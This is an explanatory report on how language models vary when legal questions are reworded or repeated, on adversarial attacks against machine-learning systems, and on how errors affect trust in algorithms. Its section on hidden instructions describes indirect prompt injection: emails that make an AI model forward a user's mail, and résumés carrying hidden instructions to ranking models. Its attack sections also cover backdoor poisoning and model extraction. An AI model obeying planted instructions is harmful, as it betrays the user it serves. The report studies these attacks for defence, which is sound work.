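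Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, responded with a test that has known answers. They hid a negotiated term in each of three real contracts and asked readers which of four options matched the hidden term. Lay readers were right about half the time, practising lawyers 59% of the time and language models 88% of the time. Six models then averaged 87% on 119 other contracts, most of them filed in 2026. Memorisation is unlikely to explain this result, because two of the models had finished training before most of these contracts were filed and were no less accurate on them.

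The models were only about 60% accurate when the hidden term reversed the usual legal or commercial arrangement. The test also measures something narrower than ordinary meaning, because it checks whether a model can recover a term that the parties wrote down and Arbel and Hoffman then hid. The parties in *Snell* had left no definition of "landscaping" to recover.

### Nine ways to ask about insurance

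In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested Newsom's approach on a larger scale. They used 138 short scenarios written for an earlier study, each about an insurance claim that the policy's wording may or may not cover. In one, a car accident damages a satnav, and the policy covers "accessories". The researchers asked 15 models about each scenario in nine ways. Some versions reversed the order of "yes or no" or offered lettered options, and others added a negation or asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement.

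Fourteen of the models had public weights and up to 70 billion parameters, and the fifteenth was GPT-4. The researchers chose mostly models with little training beyond learning to predict text, because Newsom's argument rests on the amount of text that models learn from. To score an answer, they added up the probabilities of "yes", "Yes" and "YES" as the first token and compared the total with that for "no".

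Even with the plainest question, six of the 15 models gave the same answer in at least 127 of the 138 scenarios, and three of those gave it in all 138. When the question changed from "do you agree that John is covered?" to "do you agree that John is not covered?", the share of scenarios in which Llama-70B judged the claim to be covered shifted by 44 percentage points, and by 46 points in the version trained to follow instructions. A consistent model would have reversed its yes-or-no answer and kept the same verdict on coverage.

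A model reached the same verdict under all nine phrasings in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. This makes the models seem more erratic than they were, because a single differing verdict excludes a combination from the count. One phrasing asks whether the model disagrees that John is not covered, which is confusing for people too. GPT-4 gave the same verdict under all nine phrasings in only five of the 138 scenarios, but under at least seven phrasings in 125 of them. On average, about 18% of its answers differed from its majority verdict for the scenario.

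The researchers also had answers from 1,338 native English speakers in the earlier study, about 30 for each scenario. GPT-4's probabilities for the plain question explained 60% of the variation in how many people thought a claim was covered, the best result for any model. With the most favourable cut-off, GPT-4 predicted the majority's view in 83% of scenarios, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". In some scenarios, it strongly favoured the answer most people rejected. In one, a sculptor fills a bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers water damage from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered", but only 17% of people agreed.

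### The same legal question twenty times

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested whether models change their answers when the same question is repeated word for word. They took 500 federal appeals decisions in which a three-judge panel had split two to one. They used OpenAI's o1 model to reduce each case to three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, and to change the names so that other models would not recognise the case. They then asked three models which party should win, 20 times per case, at a temperature of 0. They called a model unstable on a question if any of the 20 answers differed.

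| Model | Unstable questions | Answers that matched the court's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

They also asked o1 about 50 of the cases. It was unstable on 28% of them, despite its fixed temperature of 1.

The percentage of unstable questions is higher than the chance that a second attempt gives a different answer. If 19 of 20 answers favour one party, the question counts as unstable, but two new attempts would conflict only about 10% of the time. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 had many questions with such lopsided answers. The cases were also unusually hard, as the judges had disagreed on them. A legal expert who read pairs of conflicting answers found no unsound analysis in them. The answers conflicted because they gave the arguments different weight.

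That is little comfort to someone who relies on a single answer, because they cannot tell from a well-argued reply that the next one might favour the other side. The models also tended to be unstable on different questions. All three were unstable on only 24 of the 500, so a lawyer could not have identified the risky questions just by looking for hard ones.

### What has changed in newer models

Both studies used models that are now obsolete. Purushothama and colleagues report that Petersen and others repeated part of the insurance study in 2026 with GPT-5. When the model reasoned before answering, rewording changed its answers relatively little, but they still did not match people's answers well.

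Grading tests show a similar improvement. In *Reliability without Validity*, swapping the order of two answers reversed 18.1% of GPT-4.1's verdicts on the harder of two test sets, compared with 10.5% for the newer GPT-5.4 and about 2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Jagged Judges* (2026) gave nine recent models borderline grading tasks, such as deciding whether a comment was toxic. It repeated each question, added a string of random characters to the instructions, or swapped the order of two opposing arguments. On average across these tests, the models changed between 2% and 9% of their verdicts.

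Repeated answers differ at similar rates on legal tasks. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) asked models three questions about each of ten contracts, and asked each question three times. About 4% of the repeated answers from GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 were inconsistent. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had models mark Thai bar exam essays repeatedly at temperature 0. Claude 4.6 Opus gave practically identical marks each time, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro did not.

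None of these tests used Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's cases or their strict definition, so the 43% and 4% figures are not comparable. Models also remain less stable on open-ended work than when choosing between fixed answers. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a model listed the legal issues in court judgments twice, at temperature 0 and with a fixed random seed. The two lists overlapped by 78.3%, about as much as the model's lists overlapped with those of human experts.

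People without legal training may get less stable answers than these tests suggest. *Beyond Expert Benchmarks* rewrote expert legal questions in calm everyday language and then in the language of someone in distress. The rewording barely affected one of the three leading models tested but significantly affected another.

Results from law do not necessarily apply to medicine. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) gave models reference material to use in their answers. Medical models reliably benefited from verified sources, while legal models struggled to tell useful citations from misleading ones and reacted to superficial formatting. Larger models were more prone to this.

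### Equally accurate models that disagree

Suppose a lender is choosing between two models. Model 1 approves anyone who earns at least 40,000, and model 2 approves anyone with at least six years of credit history. The lender tests both on five past borrowers.

| Income | Years of credit history | Outcome | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 12 | Repaid | Approve | Approve |
| 50,000 | 9 | Repaid | Approve | Approve |
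| 25,000 | 2 | Defaulted | Refuse | Refuse |
| 45,000 | 3 | Repaid | Approve | Refuse |
| 30,000 | 8 | Repaid | Refuse | Approve |

Each model is right about four out of five borrowers in the test. Model 1 approves a loan for a new applicant who earns 48,000 and has four years of credit history, but model 2 rejects the same applicant. Since both models have the same test accuracy, the lender can't use it to choose between them.

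High accuracy limits this kind of disagreement but does not eliminate it. Two models that are each 94% accurate each make 600 mistakes per 10,000 applicants. If they share 400 of those mistakes, each makes 200 that the other avoids, so they disagree about 400 applicants. If they share none, they disagree about 1,200.

On Arbel and Hoffman's 119 contracts, the six models had similar accuracy, from 84% to 92%. All six were right about 87 contracts and all six were wrong about five. For the other 27, nearly a quarter of the total, whether a court got the right answer would have depended on which model it used. The models came from different developers, so they differ by more than a random seed. Each also answered only once per contract, so some of the disagreement could be run-to-run variation.

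Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found more disagreement on harder questions. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 matched the courts about equally often, but gave the same answer only 79% of the time.

### Sensitivity created by the scoring method

Part of the measured sensitivity may come from how researchers score answers. A model's most likely first token does not always match the answer it would go on to write. Arbel and Hoffman cite research in which the two conflicted more than 60% of the time for some models.

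They raise this objection to a study by the law professor Jonathan Choi, who tested models on 2,000 rewordings of each of five contract disputes. By their calculation, first-token probabilities for one dispute imply that at least 28% of the rewordings reversed the verdict. When Choi instead asked the model to state its confidence, the figure was at most 3.5%. With a difference that large, at least one of the two methods must be a poor guide to what the model would tell a judge.

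Purushothama and colleagues anticipated the problem and compared their first-token scores with answers they extracted by hand from the models' text. They found the first-token scores more robust. This supports using first-token scores for the models they tested, some of which wrote unclear replies, but not for current models that reason at length before answering.

The scoring objection does not apply to Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, who had each model write out its analysis before naming the winner. Some of Choi's result also stands despite the objection. Arbel and Hoffman calculate that rewording reversed GPT-4.1's verdict at most 3% of the time in two of the five disputes, but between 28% and 52% in two others. They point out that all five came from the most contested questions that reach appeal courts. Judges are most likely to want help with such questions.

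### Human judges as the baseline

Supporters of language models also argue that critics hold them to a standard that people don't meet. Evidence for this includes an experiment in which Klerman and Spamann gave 61 American federal judges an invented case about a car accident. The judges had to decide whether the law of Kansas or Nebraska applied. The injured passenger's losses came to $750,000, but Kansas law capped the award at $250,000. Some judges had to apply a fixed rule, which selected the state where the accident happened, and others a looser standard, which pointed to the state where both people lived.

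The judges chose the legally correct state 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Posner and Saran (2026) gave the same materials to GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro in *Silicon Formalism*, and both models were correct every time. Some older models that did not reason before answering did slightly worse than the judges.

Posner and Saran warn against treating every departure from the expected answer as a mistake. A loose standard gives judges discretion, and some may have used that discretion to reach what they considered a just result. The case also had an answer fixed in advance, unlike the split decisions on which earlier models wavered. Models can also be swayed by irrelevant details. In their earlier *Judge AI* (2026), about a war crimes appeal, half of the newer models that could read the full case file were influenced by how sympathetic the defendant seemed.

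People also disagree about the meaning of words. Choi asked people and models questions such as whether a taco is a sandwich. Arbel and Hoffman calculate from his data that a typical person's answer was 21 to 23 percentage points from the average human answer. The models' answers were 20 to 24 points from it, so by this measure they were about as far from the consensus as a typical person's.

These figures measure how much people differ from one another, not how often one person would change their mind about an identical case. Researchers can't easily measure such changes, because a judge who sees the same case again remembers the first decision. A famous study found that parole boards became harsher over the course of a session and more lenient after a meal break, but Arbel and Hoffman note that later researchers attributed much of the pattern to the order in which cases came up.

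For someone who cannot choose their judge, disagreement between judges has much the same effect as randomness in a model's answers. It is therefore fair to compare models with people on consistency, and on rule-bound questions the models now do better. But a widely used model applies the same quirks to everyone, whereas quirks vary among judges. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared people and models on 25 questions about what is legally reasonable. The models' answers were more uniform and appeared to favour governments and companies more. Replacing many judges with one such model would make court decisions more predictable, but they would all lean the same way.

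### Voting, training and abstention

The simplest remedy for run-to-run variation is to ask the model several times and take the majority answer. If a model favours one party 70% of the time, the majority of five answers favours that party about 84% of the time, and the majority of 21 does so about 97% of the time. Voting helps least on the questions where the model is most unstable, and not at all where it is evenly split. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that two small, older models changed about 14% of their verdicts on repetition, mostly on a few questions where the verdict was close to a coin toss.

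Some developers avoid the problem by building models that only choose between given options. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested each of five such models twice on 50 questions. Four made the same choice both times on every question, and the fifth did so on 96% of them.

A repeated answer can still be wrong. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same answer in all 12 attempts at 25 of the 30 contract questions, but four of those 25 answers were wrong, and majority voting would not have corrected them.

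Models can be trained to answer more consistently when a question is reworded. In *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025) grouped differently worded versions of a question and rewarded a model for giving informative answers whose information content varied little across the group. This reduced variation in advice about jobs and investments. They used a very small model, with about a billion adjustable numbers, so the result may not hold for large ones. Their reward relies on a statistical measure of how much information an answer contains, so two answers could score the same while recommending different jobs.

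An ensemble, which combines the answers of several different models, reduces dependence on any one of them. It works best when the models make different mistakes, but models trained on similar text often make the same ones. All six of Arbel and Hoffman's models got the same five contracts wrong, and on two of those they all chose the same wrong option.

Disagreement between models is a useful warning, however. *Jagged Judges* found that the size of the majority among several models was the best easily computed predictor of which verdicts were unstable. An organisation can therefore have its system abstain, passing a case to a person when the models disagree. A lender, for example, could train several equally accurate classifiers and review the applicants on whom they differ.

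Arbel and Hoffman's six models all agreed on 89 contracts and were correct on 87 of them, or 98%. The other 30 contracts, a quarter of the total, would go to a person. The models were right on about 57% of those, while the lawyers in the separate three-contract test scored 59%. The comparison is rough because the contracts were different, but it suggests that a person given the difficult cases may not decide them much better than the models.

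## How these behaviours give attackers a way in

An unexpected behaviour becomes a vulnerability when someone can find it, trigger it at will and benefit from it. In the loan example, a rounding error could cause the model to refuse someone near the threshold who would otherwise be approved. An applicant who knows which entries raise the score could use the same sensitivity to get approved. Predictive multiplicity is less useful to an attacker, because an applicant cannot make the lender retrain its model.

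Rare failures also matter more when someone looks for them. If a model misclassifies one input in 100,000, its developers may reasonably ignore the problem, but an attacker needs only one such input and may be able to submit it repeatedly.

### Attack surfaces and threat models

An attack surface is every point where an adversary can influence a system or extract something from it. The lender's attack surface includes the repayment records it trains its model on, the software it downloads, the application form, documents that applicants upload, and the decisions it sends back. A threat model describes what the adversary wants, knows and can change.

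*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the standard terms for attacks. An integrity violation makes a model produce the output the attacker wants. An availability breakdown makes the model slow or useless for everyone, and a privacy compromise reveals its training data or inner workings. For models that generate text or images, the taxonomy adds misuse, in which someone gets around the developer's restrictions.

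A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box attackers fall in between. Attackers also differ in what they control. For example, a loan applicant can change the application form but not the lender's old records. A contractor who labels those records can change them but may never see a new application.

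### Evasion

In an evasion attack, someone alters an input so that a trained model gets it wrong. The gradient methods for computing adversarial examples require white-box access, but attackers without it can use other methods. If a system returns scores, an attacker can estimate the gradient from the scores of slightly different inputs. If it returns only a decision, the attacker can search along the boundary where the decision changes. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That is feasible against an online service open to anyone, but not against a lender that lets each person apply twice a year.

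In laboratory demonstrations, researchers have misled face recognition with printed eyeglass frames and made a classifier misread road signs by adding black and white stickers. Recorded incidents tend to be cruder. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the checks that several American states used for unemployment benefits. People wore masks or presented deepfakes, photographs or videos of somebody else. The figure excludes any attempts that ID.me missed. Federal prosecutors later said that a New Jersey man had used wigs to get fake driving licences past ID.me, as part of a $2.5 million fraud. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) describes a larger case in China, in which attackers used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a tax office's face check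 and obtained $77 million with false invoices.

The best evidence about attackers' methods comes from a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are websites that imitate real ones to steal passwords. Vassilev and colleagues summarise a study by Apruzzese and others, who found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector's image classifier was unsure about. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images and had not used optimisation. The sample left out any pages that the detector confidently passed as safe, so it could have missed more sophisticated attacks. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese and others for the claim that there is no concrete evidence that a real attacker has ever used gradients to evade software that detects network intrusions.

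*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that attackers without gradients could still try random changes and keep whichever works best. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) examined deployed systems with millions of users and concluded that unsophisticated attacks were more likely than tiny perturbations and just as hard to stop. They often traced vulnerabilities to the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. For example, if one model fails to reject an invalid input, the next has to process data it was never meant to handle.

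### Poisoning

Poisoning alters what a model learns. An attacker may add false training records, change the labels on real ones or tamper with the model's parameters. Some poisoning lowers overall accuracy, which developers can usually see in test results. Targeted poisoning changes the output for a few chosen inputs. Backdoor poisoning trains the model to respond to a trigger. In a 2017 demonstration, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels, and the classifier then gave the new label to any image with the patch. Ordinary test images do not contain the trigger, so accuracy on them cannot reveal the backdoor.

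Poisoning is hard because the attacker has to influence training. The three incidents that Vassilev and colleagues list all involved systems that kept learning after release. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its Tay chatbot within a day because Twitter users taught it to post racist messages. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Other attackers submitted many slightly different samples of one ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform, so that the malware-checking service VirusTotal would misclassify the whole family.

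### Extraction and transfer

An attacker can also use a model's answers to build a copy of it. Suppose the lender adds up ten weighted features and a constant, and tells every applicant their exact total. The formula has 11 unknown numbers, so an attacker can work them all out from 11 sufficiently different applications. If the lender reveals only whether it approved the loan, each answer carries much less information and the attacker needs many more applications.

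Large neural networks are harder to copy. Vassilev and colleagues report that exact extraction is impossible, and that even making a copy with identical outputs can take too much computation to be practical. An approximate copy is often enough for an attacker. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which researchers copied models hosted by Microsoft, IBM, Google and others. The copies were more than 80% accurate and cost less than $3.

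Extraction makes evasion easier because the attacker has white-box access to the copy. They can compute an adversarial example on the copy and send it to the original. This often works because models that learn from similar data tend to rely on the same faint patterns, as Ilyas and colleagues found. Researchers used this method against the email security company Proofpoint. They trained a copy of its filter on information the product left in emails, then wrote messages that got past the real filter. Vassilev and colleagues say this demonstration did not lead to attacks by criminals.

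Transfer is less reliable when the attacker has to guess how the original model works. Raff and colleagues cite tests in which such attacks succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attacks. How much protection this gives depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. At 33%, five independent attempts would give an 86% chance of at least one success, but a traveller at a border gate may get only one attempt.

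A model's answers can also reveal whose data it was trained on. Training reduces the loss on training examples, so an unusually low loss on a person's record suggests that the record was among them. If the model was trained on patients with a rare disease, knowing that someone's record was included would reveal their diagnosis.

### Instructions hidden in documents

A language model receives its user's instructions and any document it is given as one sequence of text, and it may follow instructions in the document. NIST calls attacks that exploit this weakness indirect prompt injection. Researchers have demonstrated emails that make an AI assistant forward a user's other messages to an attacker, or send the same malicious instructions to everyone in the user's address book.

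In hiring, the practice has moved well beyond the laboratory. Applicants used to fill their résumés with invisible keywords such as "Microsoft Excel", and some now hide instructions to the model that ranks them. Estimates of how many do so vary widely:

- ManpowerGroup, the largest American staffing firm, detects hidden text in about 100,000 résumés a year, roughly 10% of those it scans with AI, according to The Star (2025).
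- In a survey by the hiring platform Greenhouse, 41% of American job seekers admitted using hidden text or prompt injections, Fortune (2025) reports.
- Greenhouse also estimates that only 1% of applications contain such tricks, according to The Independent.

The survey counts people and the other two figures count documents, so someone who tried the trick in one of a hundred applications would raise the survey figure much more than the others. ManpowerGroup's figure may also include old-fashioned keywords, not just instructions. The share of applications with hidden instructions is therefore probably much closer to 1% or 10% than to 41%.

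These figures don't measure whether the trick works. The study described in Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* deliberately did not test how hidden prompts in résumés affect hiring. The researchers also cautioned that some applicants may have used a template without knowing that it contained hidden text. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, ran controlled experiments on a subtler version, self-promotional text that adds no qualifications but is meant to influence the model. Software that searches for invisible text would miss this text if the applicant left it visible, and it is hard to distinguish from ordinary boasting.

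Vassilev and colleagues say that current defences do not stop every form of prompt injection and suggest that designers assume some attacks will succeed. The law firm Mintz (2026) similarly recommends that employers use human review, limit each tool's access to the data it needs, and require confirmation before any sensitive action.

### Incentives in medicine and law

Medical billing creates a motive for evasion. Suppose an insurer uses a classifier to decide whether a scan justifies an operation. The clinic that submits the scan controls the image file and earns money if the operation is approved. In a 2019 *Science* paper, Finlayson and colleagues raised the possibility of attacks on medical machine learning. Raff and colleagues discuss the example of someone altering a scan to change a cancer diagnosis, and object that altering the patient's record would be much easier. This is a good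 objection if the attacker is an outside hacker, but a weaker one if the attacker is a clinic whose insurer compares the record with the scan. Still, Raff and colleagues find that hospitals do not yet seem to suffer such attacks, and that the criminals who target them mostly use ransomware.

A lawyer who wants a chatbot to support an interpretation can keep rewording the question. This requires no technical skill, and the judge would see only the wording the lawyer chose to submit. Arbel and Hoffman calculated that rewording reversed GPT-4.1's verdict at least 28% of the time in two of five contract disputes. At that rate, a lawyer who tried ten wordings at random would have a 96% chance of finding at least one that favoured their client, though this is an inference from test results, not a recorded case. A court could prevent such selective rewording by having both sides agree on the question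 before anyone runs the query.

### Attacks that exploit or create bias

An attacker can use poisoning to target one group. Suppose 200 of the lender's 10,000 training records come from one neighbourhood, where 170 borrowers repaid and 30 defaulted. If the model gives each resident the neighbourhood's repayment rate as a score, they all get 0.85, above the threshold of 0.8. If an attacker then adds 13 false defaults from that neighbourhood, the score falls to 170/213, just under 0.8, and the lender refuses every resident. A rival lender could profit from this by lending to the reliable borrowers.

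The false records are only 0.13% of the data. On 10,000 genuine test cases with the same mix of people, the lender would wrongly refuse 170 good borrowers and correctly refuse 30 bad ones. Overall accuracy would drop by 1.4 percentage points, which might be mistaken for normal variation after retraining, but accuracy in the neighbourhood would fall from 85% to 15%. Real models combine many features, so the number of false records needed would differ. Vassilev and colleagues call this subpopulation poisoning and report that it takes few records, in proportion to the size of the group. They also cite a proof that defences against it have limits.

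Bias can help an impostor choose a target. Suppose a bank's face check wrongly accepts a stranger once in 10,000 attempts on group A's accounts and once in 500 attempts on group B's. An impostor who tries 100 stolen accounts has about a 1% chance of getting into at least one if they all belong to group A, but about an 18% chance if they all belong to group B. If group B holds a tenth of the bank's accounts, the average error rate is about one in 3,400, which understates the risk because an impostor can choose to target group B.

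These rates are invented, but a twentyfold gap is realistic. The National Physical Laboratory tested police software that had an even larger gap between Black women and Black men at one threshold. However, that software searched a large database, whereas a bank compares each face with one customer's.

Defences can add to the inequality. Vassilev and colleagues note that systems optimised for robustness may be less fair as well as less accurate.

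### Managing attacks without a robust model

Raff and colleagues argue that most companies should protect the system around a model instead of making the model robust. They estimate that robust training can require 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. That is far above the ninefold increase for ten-step adversarial training, though a ninefold increase is still substantial. A robust model also makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

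They then ask when the protection is worth those extra mistakes. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary mistake costs cₙ and a successful attack costs cₐ. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model is as accurate on attacked inputs as on any others. Leaving training costs aside, the two models are equally good when

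cₙ(1 − p)z = cₐp(A − z).

The left side is the harm from the extra ordinary mistakes, and the right side is the harm the robust model prevents by stopping attacks. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, this simplifies to z = pA. When the standard model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the robust model is worthwhile only if its accuracy is at least 94.05%.

Raff and colleagues also argue that most kinds of attack are unlikely for an average company:

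| Attack | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Realistic | Realistic | Impractical |
| Extracting data or the model | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |

"Solvable" means a company can greatly reduce the risk by other means, such as differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit what the outputs reveal about any one person. The ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements.

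Raff and colleagues' last premise is that better system design can make the remaining attacks rarer at a lower cost. A company can add a digital signature to each training record and its label, which exposes any later tampering. It can also require users to register before they send queries, retrain regularly so that old attacks stop working, and carefully check a random sample of decisions. Raff and colleagues reviewed eight well-known cases and concluded that measures outside the model would have been enough in most. The Chinese tax office, for example, could have required people to register in person and sign with a cryptographic key. However, robust methods were one of the few viable options for the antivirus product Cylance, which attackers could take apart on their own computers.

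Evtimov and colleagues offer some independent support. In their tests, attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even when they knew every detail of the system, so blocking users after several suspicious inputs would make an attack harder.

The strongest reply, which Raff and colleagues acknowledge, is that a successful attack and an ordinary mistake rarely do equal harm. A borrower approved by mistake may still repay some of the loan, while a fraudster can move all the money beyond the reach of the courts. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the break-even loss of accuracy in their example rises from 0.95 points to 8.7. But their formula also overstates the benefit of robust models, which still fail on many attacked inputs. On Bunzel's averages for CIFAR-10, a robust model loses 7.6 points of clean accuracy and misclassifies 46.6% of attacked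 images. If 1% of images are attacks, such a model is worth using only when a successful attack does more than about 14 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. The ratio could be higher than that for loan fraud, but probably not for mislabelled holiday photographs.

The attack rate can rise, because someone who finds an input that works will use it again. The low rating for poisoning is also hard to reconcile with the attacks on Gmail and VirusTotal. Raff and colleagues left out cases that relied on human effort alone, such as Tay. Nobody has tested whether the remedies they propose would have worked. Human review, which employers' lawyers recommend, did little to correct the health care tool that Obermeyer and colleagues studied.

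Raff and colleagues make exceptions for governments, banks and companies that supply models to others, and they expect attacks on models to become more attractive as companies close off easier routes. Their argument is most convincing for a business whose attackers have little to gain or must identify themselves. Many organisations that make legally regulated decisions fall under the exceptions and may need both a robust model and a well-designed system.

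### Legal risks for researchers

Outsiders found some of these weaknesses by testing products they did not own. In the United States, such tests can fall under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which allows prosecutions and private lawsuits. In 2020 Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues analysed how two of its provisions would apply to a researcher with a legitimate account. One prohibits obtaining information by exceeding authorised access, and the other prohibits intentionally damaging a computer by sending it code or commands.

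Appeal courts disagreed at the time about what "exceeds authorized access" meant. Under the broader reading, extracting a model could be illegal if the terms of service banned reverse engineering. Under the narrower one, a researcher exceeded authorized access only by getting past a technical barrier, so neither evasion nor extraction through ordinary queries would count. In June 2021 the Supreme Court chose a narrow reading in *Van Buren v. United States* and held that an improper purpose alone does not make access unlawful. It left open whether contracts and policies, as well as technical barriers, can define the limits of access.

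That decision reduced the risk for researchers who only send queries, but it did not address the provision on damage. Siva Kumar and colleagues think poisoning a live system probably violates that provision, because it impairs the system's integrity. In May 2022 the Justice Department adopted a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research, but companies can still sue, including under state law for breach of their terms of service. Siva Kumar and colleagues point out that such terms are more likely to deter researchers, who read them, than criminals.

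## Whether unexpected behaviour reduces trust

Unexpected behaviour can reduce trust in one sense of the word but not in another. In research on organisations, trust usually means a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions. A loan officer trusts a model in this sense if she is prepared to lend on its score without checking, even though a wrong score would cost the bank money. Toreini, Aitken and colleagues (2020), in *Technologies for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, call a system trustworthy if its properties justify placing trust in it. Reliance is what people actually do, such as following the score.

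A model can be trustworthy, trusted or used without the other two being true. A bank may have an accurate and fair model that its loan officer neither trusts nor uses because she has read about a scandal involving other software. She may be eager to rely on a new model with impressive test figures before the bank has installed it, even though it assesses one group of applicants badly. Or the bank may order her to follow the scores of a faulty model that she distrusts.

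People also trust for several reasons. *The relationship between trust in AI and trustworthy machine learning technologies* (Toreini, Aitken and colleagues, 2019) uses a framework in which people judge others by their ability, benevolence and integrity, to which later researchers added predictability. Unexpected behaviour could damage any of these. A model that fails on an easy case seems less able, one that makes more mistakes about one group seems to lack integrity, and one that changes its answers is unpredictable.

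The usual argument has three premises: people notice the behaviour, noticing it lowers their trust, and lower trust makes them use the model less.

### What people notice

Individuals rarely see the evidence of unequal treatment. A refused applicant in group B knows about their own refusal, but not how the lender treated similar people in group A. ProPublica needed the records of thousands of defendants to find the gap in COMPAS's error rates. In a survey of 100 students, *AI, Bias, and Inclusion* (2026) found that 89% agreed that AI can be biased, but only 41% said they had experienced such bias, and 37% were unsure. Some of the 41% may have been mistaken, because a single bad answer does not establish bias.

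Run-to-run variation is easier to detect, but only for someone who asks the same question twice. Even a contradiction within one answer can have little effect. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 Americans difficult factual questions and the answers of a fictional chatbot that was wrong half the time. Three of its 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the chatbot stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.

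Participants agreed with the self-contradictory wrong answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. The contradictions may not account for the whole gap, because they arose by chance and the questions differed. But most participants either missed the contradiction or accepted the answer anyway.

### Confidence after seeing mistakes

The best-known evidence that mistakes lower trust comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In its first experiment, 361 people acted as university admissions officers and predicted the class percentiles of real business students. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see the results of 15 predictions by the model, by the participant, by both or by neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions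 or their own would determine their bonus in the next round. The bonus paid $1 for each of ten predictions that came within five percentiles of the truth.

People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, although it would have earned them an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 from their own predictions. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves.

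Three more experiments varied what people saw. In two of them, people ranked American states by number of airline passengers, and in the other they chose between the model and another participant. Judging from the reported statistics, seeing the model's results lowered confidence in it by between 0.2 and 0.7 standard deviations across the four experiments. Most people who saw both sets of results saw the model do better. Even they were less likely to choose it than people who had not seen its results, though the difference was not statistically significant in one of the four experiments.

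Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, seem to contradict this. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave them advice and let them revise their guess. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, but half were told that it came from an algorithm and half that it came from other people. The researchers measured the weight on advice, which is the share of the distance between the first guess and the advice that a person moved:

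weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

On average, people moved 45% of the way from their first guess toward the advice when it came from an algorithm and 30% when it came from other people, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would typically have moved to 152 on an algorithm's advice and to 149 on other people's. The effect was about as large when 286 people predicted romantic attraction. When Logg and colleagues described that experiment to 119 researchers, the researchers on average predicted the opposite result.

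The two sets of findings are compatible because Logg and colleagues never showed participants how accurate the algorithm had been. In one experiment, they reused the airline task with 403 people who had seen no results. Of those offered the choice, 88% chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate, and 66% chose it over their own. People therefore seem to start with considerable trust in algorithms and lose some of it when they see mistakes. Experience of the task may also matter. Logg and colleagues found that 70 national security professionals gave little weight to advice from either source and forecast less accurately than ordinary participants who received the algorithm's advice.

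### Strange, biased and inconsistent errors

Both sets of experiments concern ordinary inaccuracy. Testing whether unexpected behaviour reduces trust further requires keeping the number and seriousness of the errors constant and changing only their pattern, which few studies do.

The clearest recent test is by Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written instructions. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success paid 50 cents. The bidding procedure gave them an incentive to bid what the chance was worth to them.

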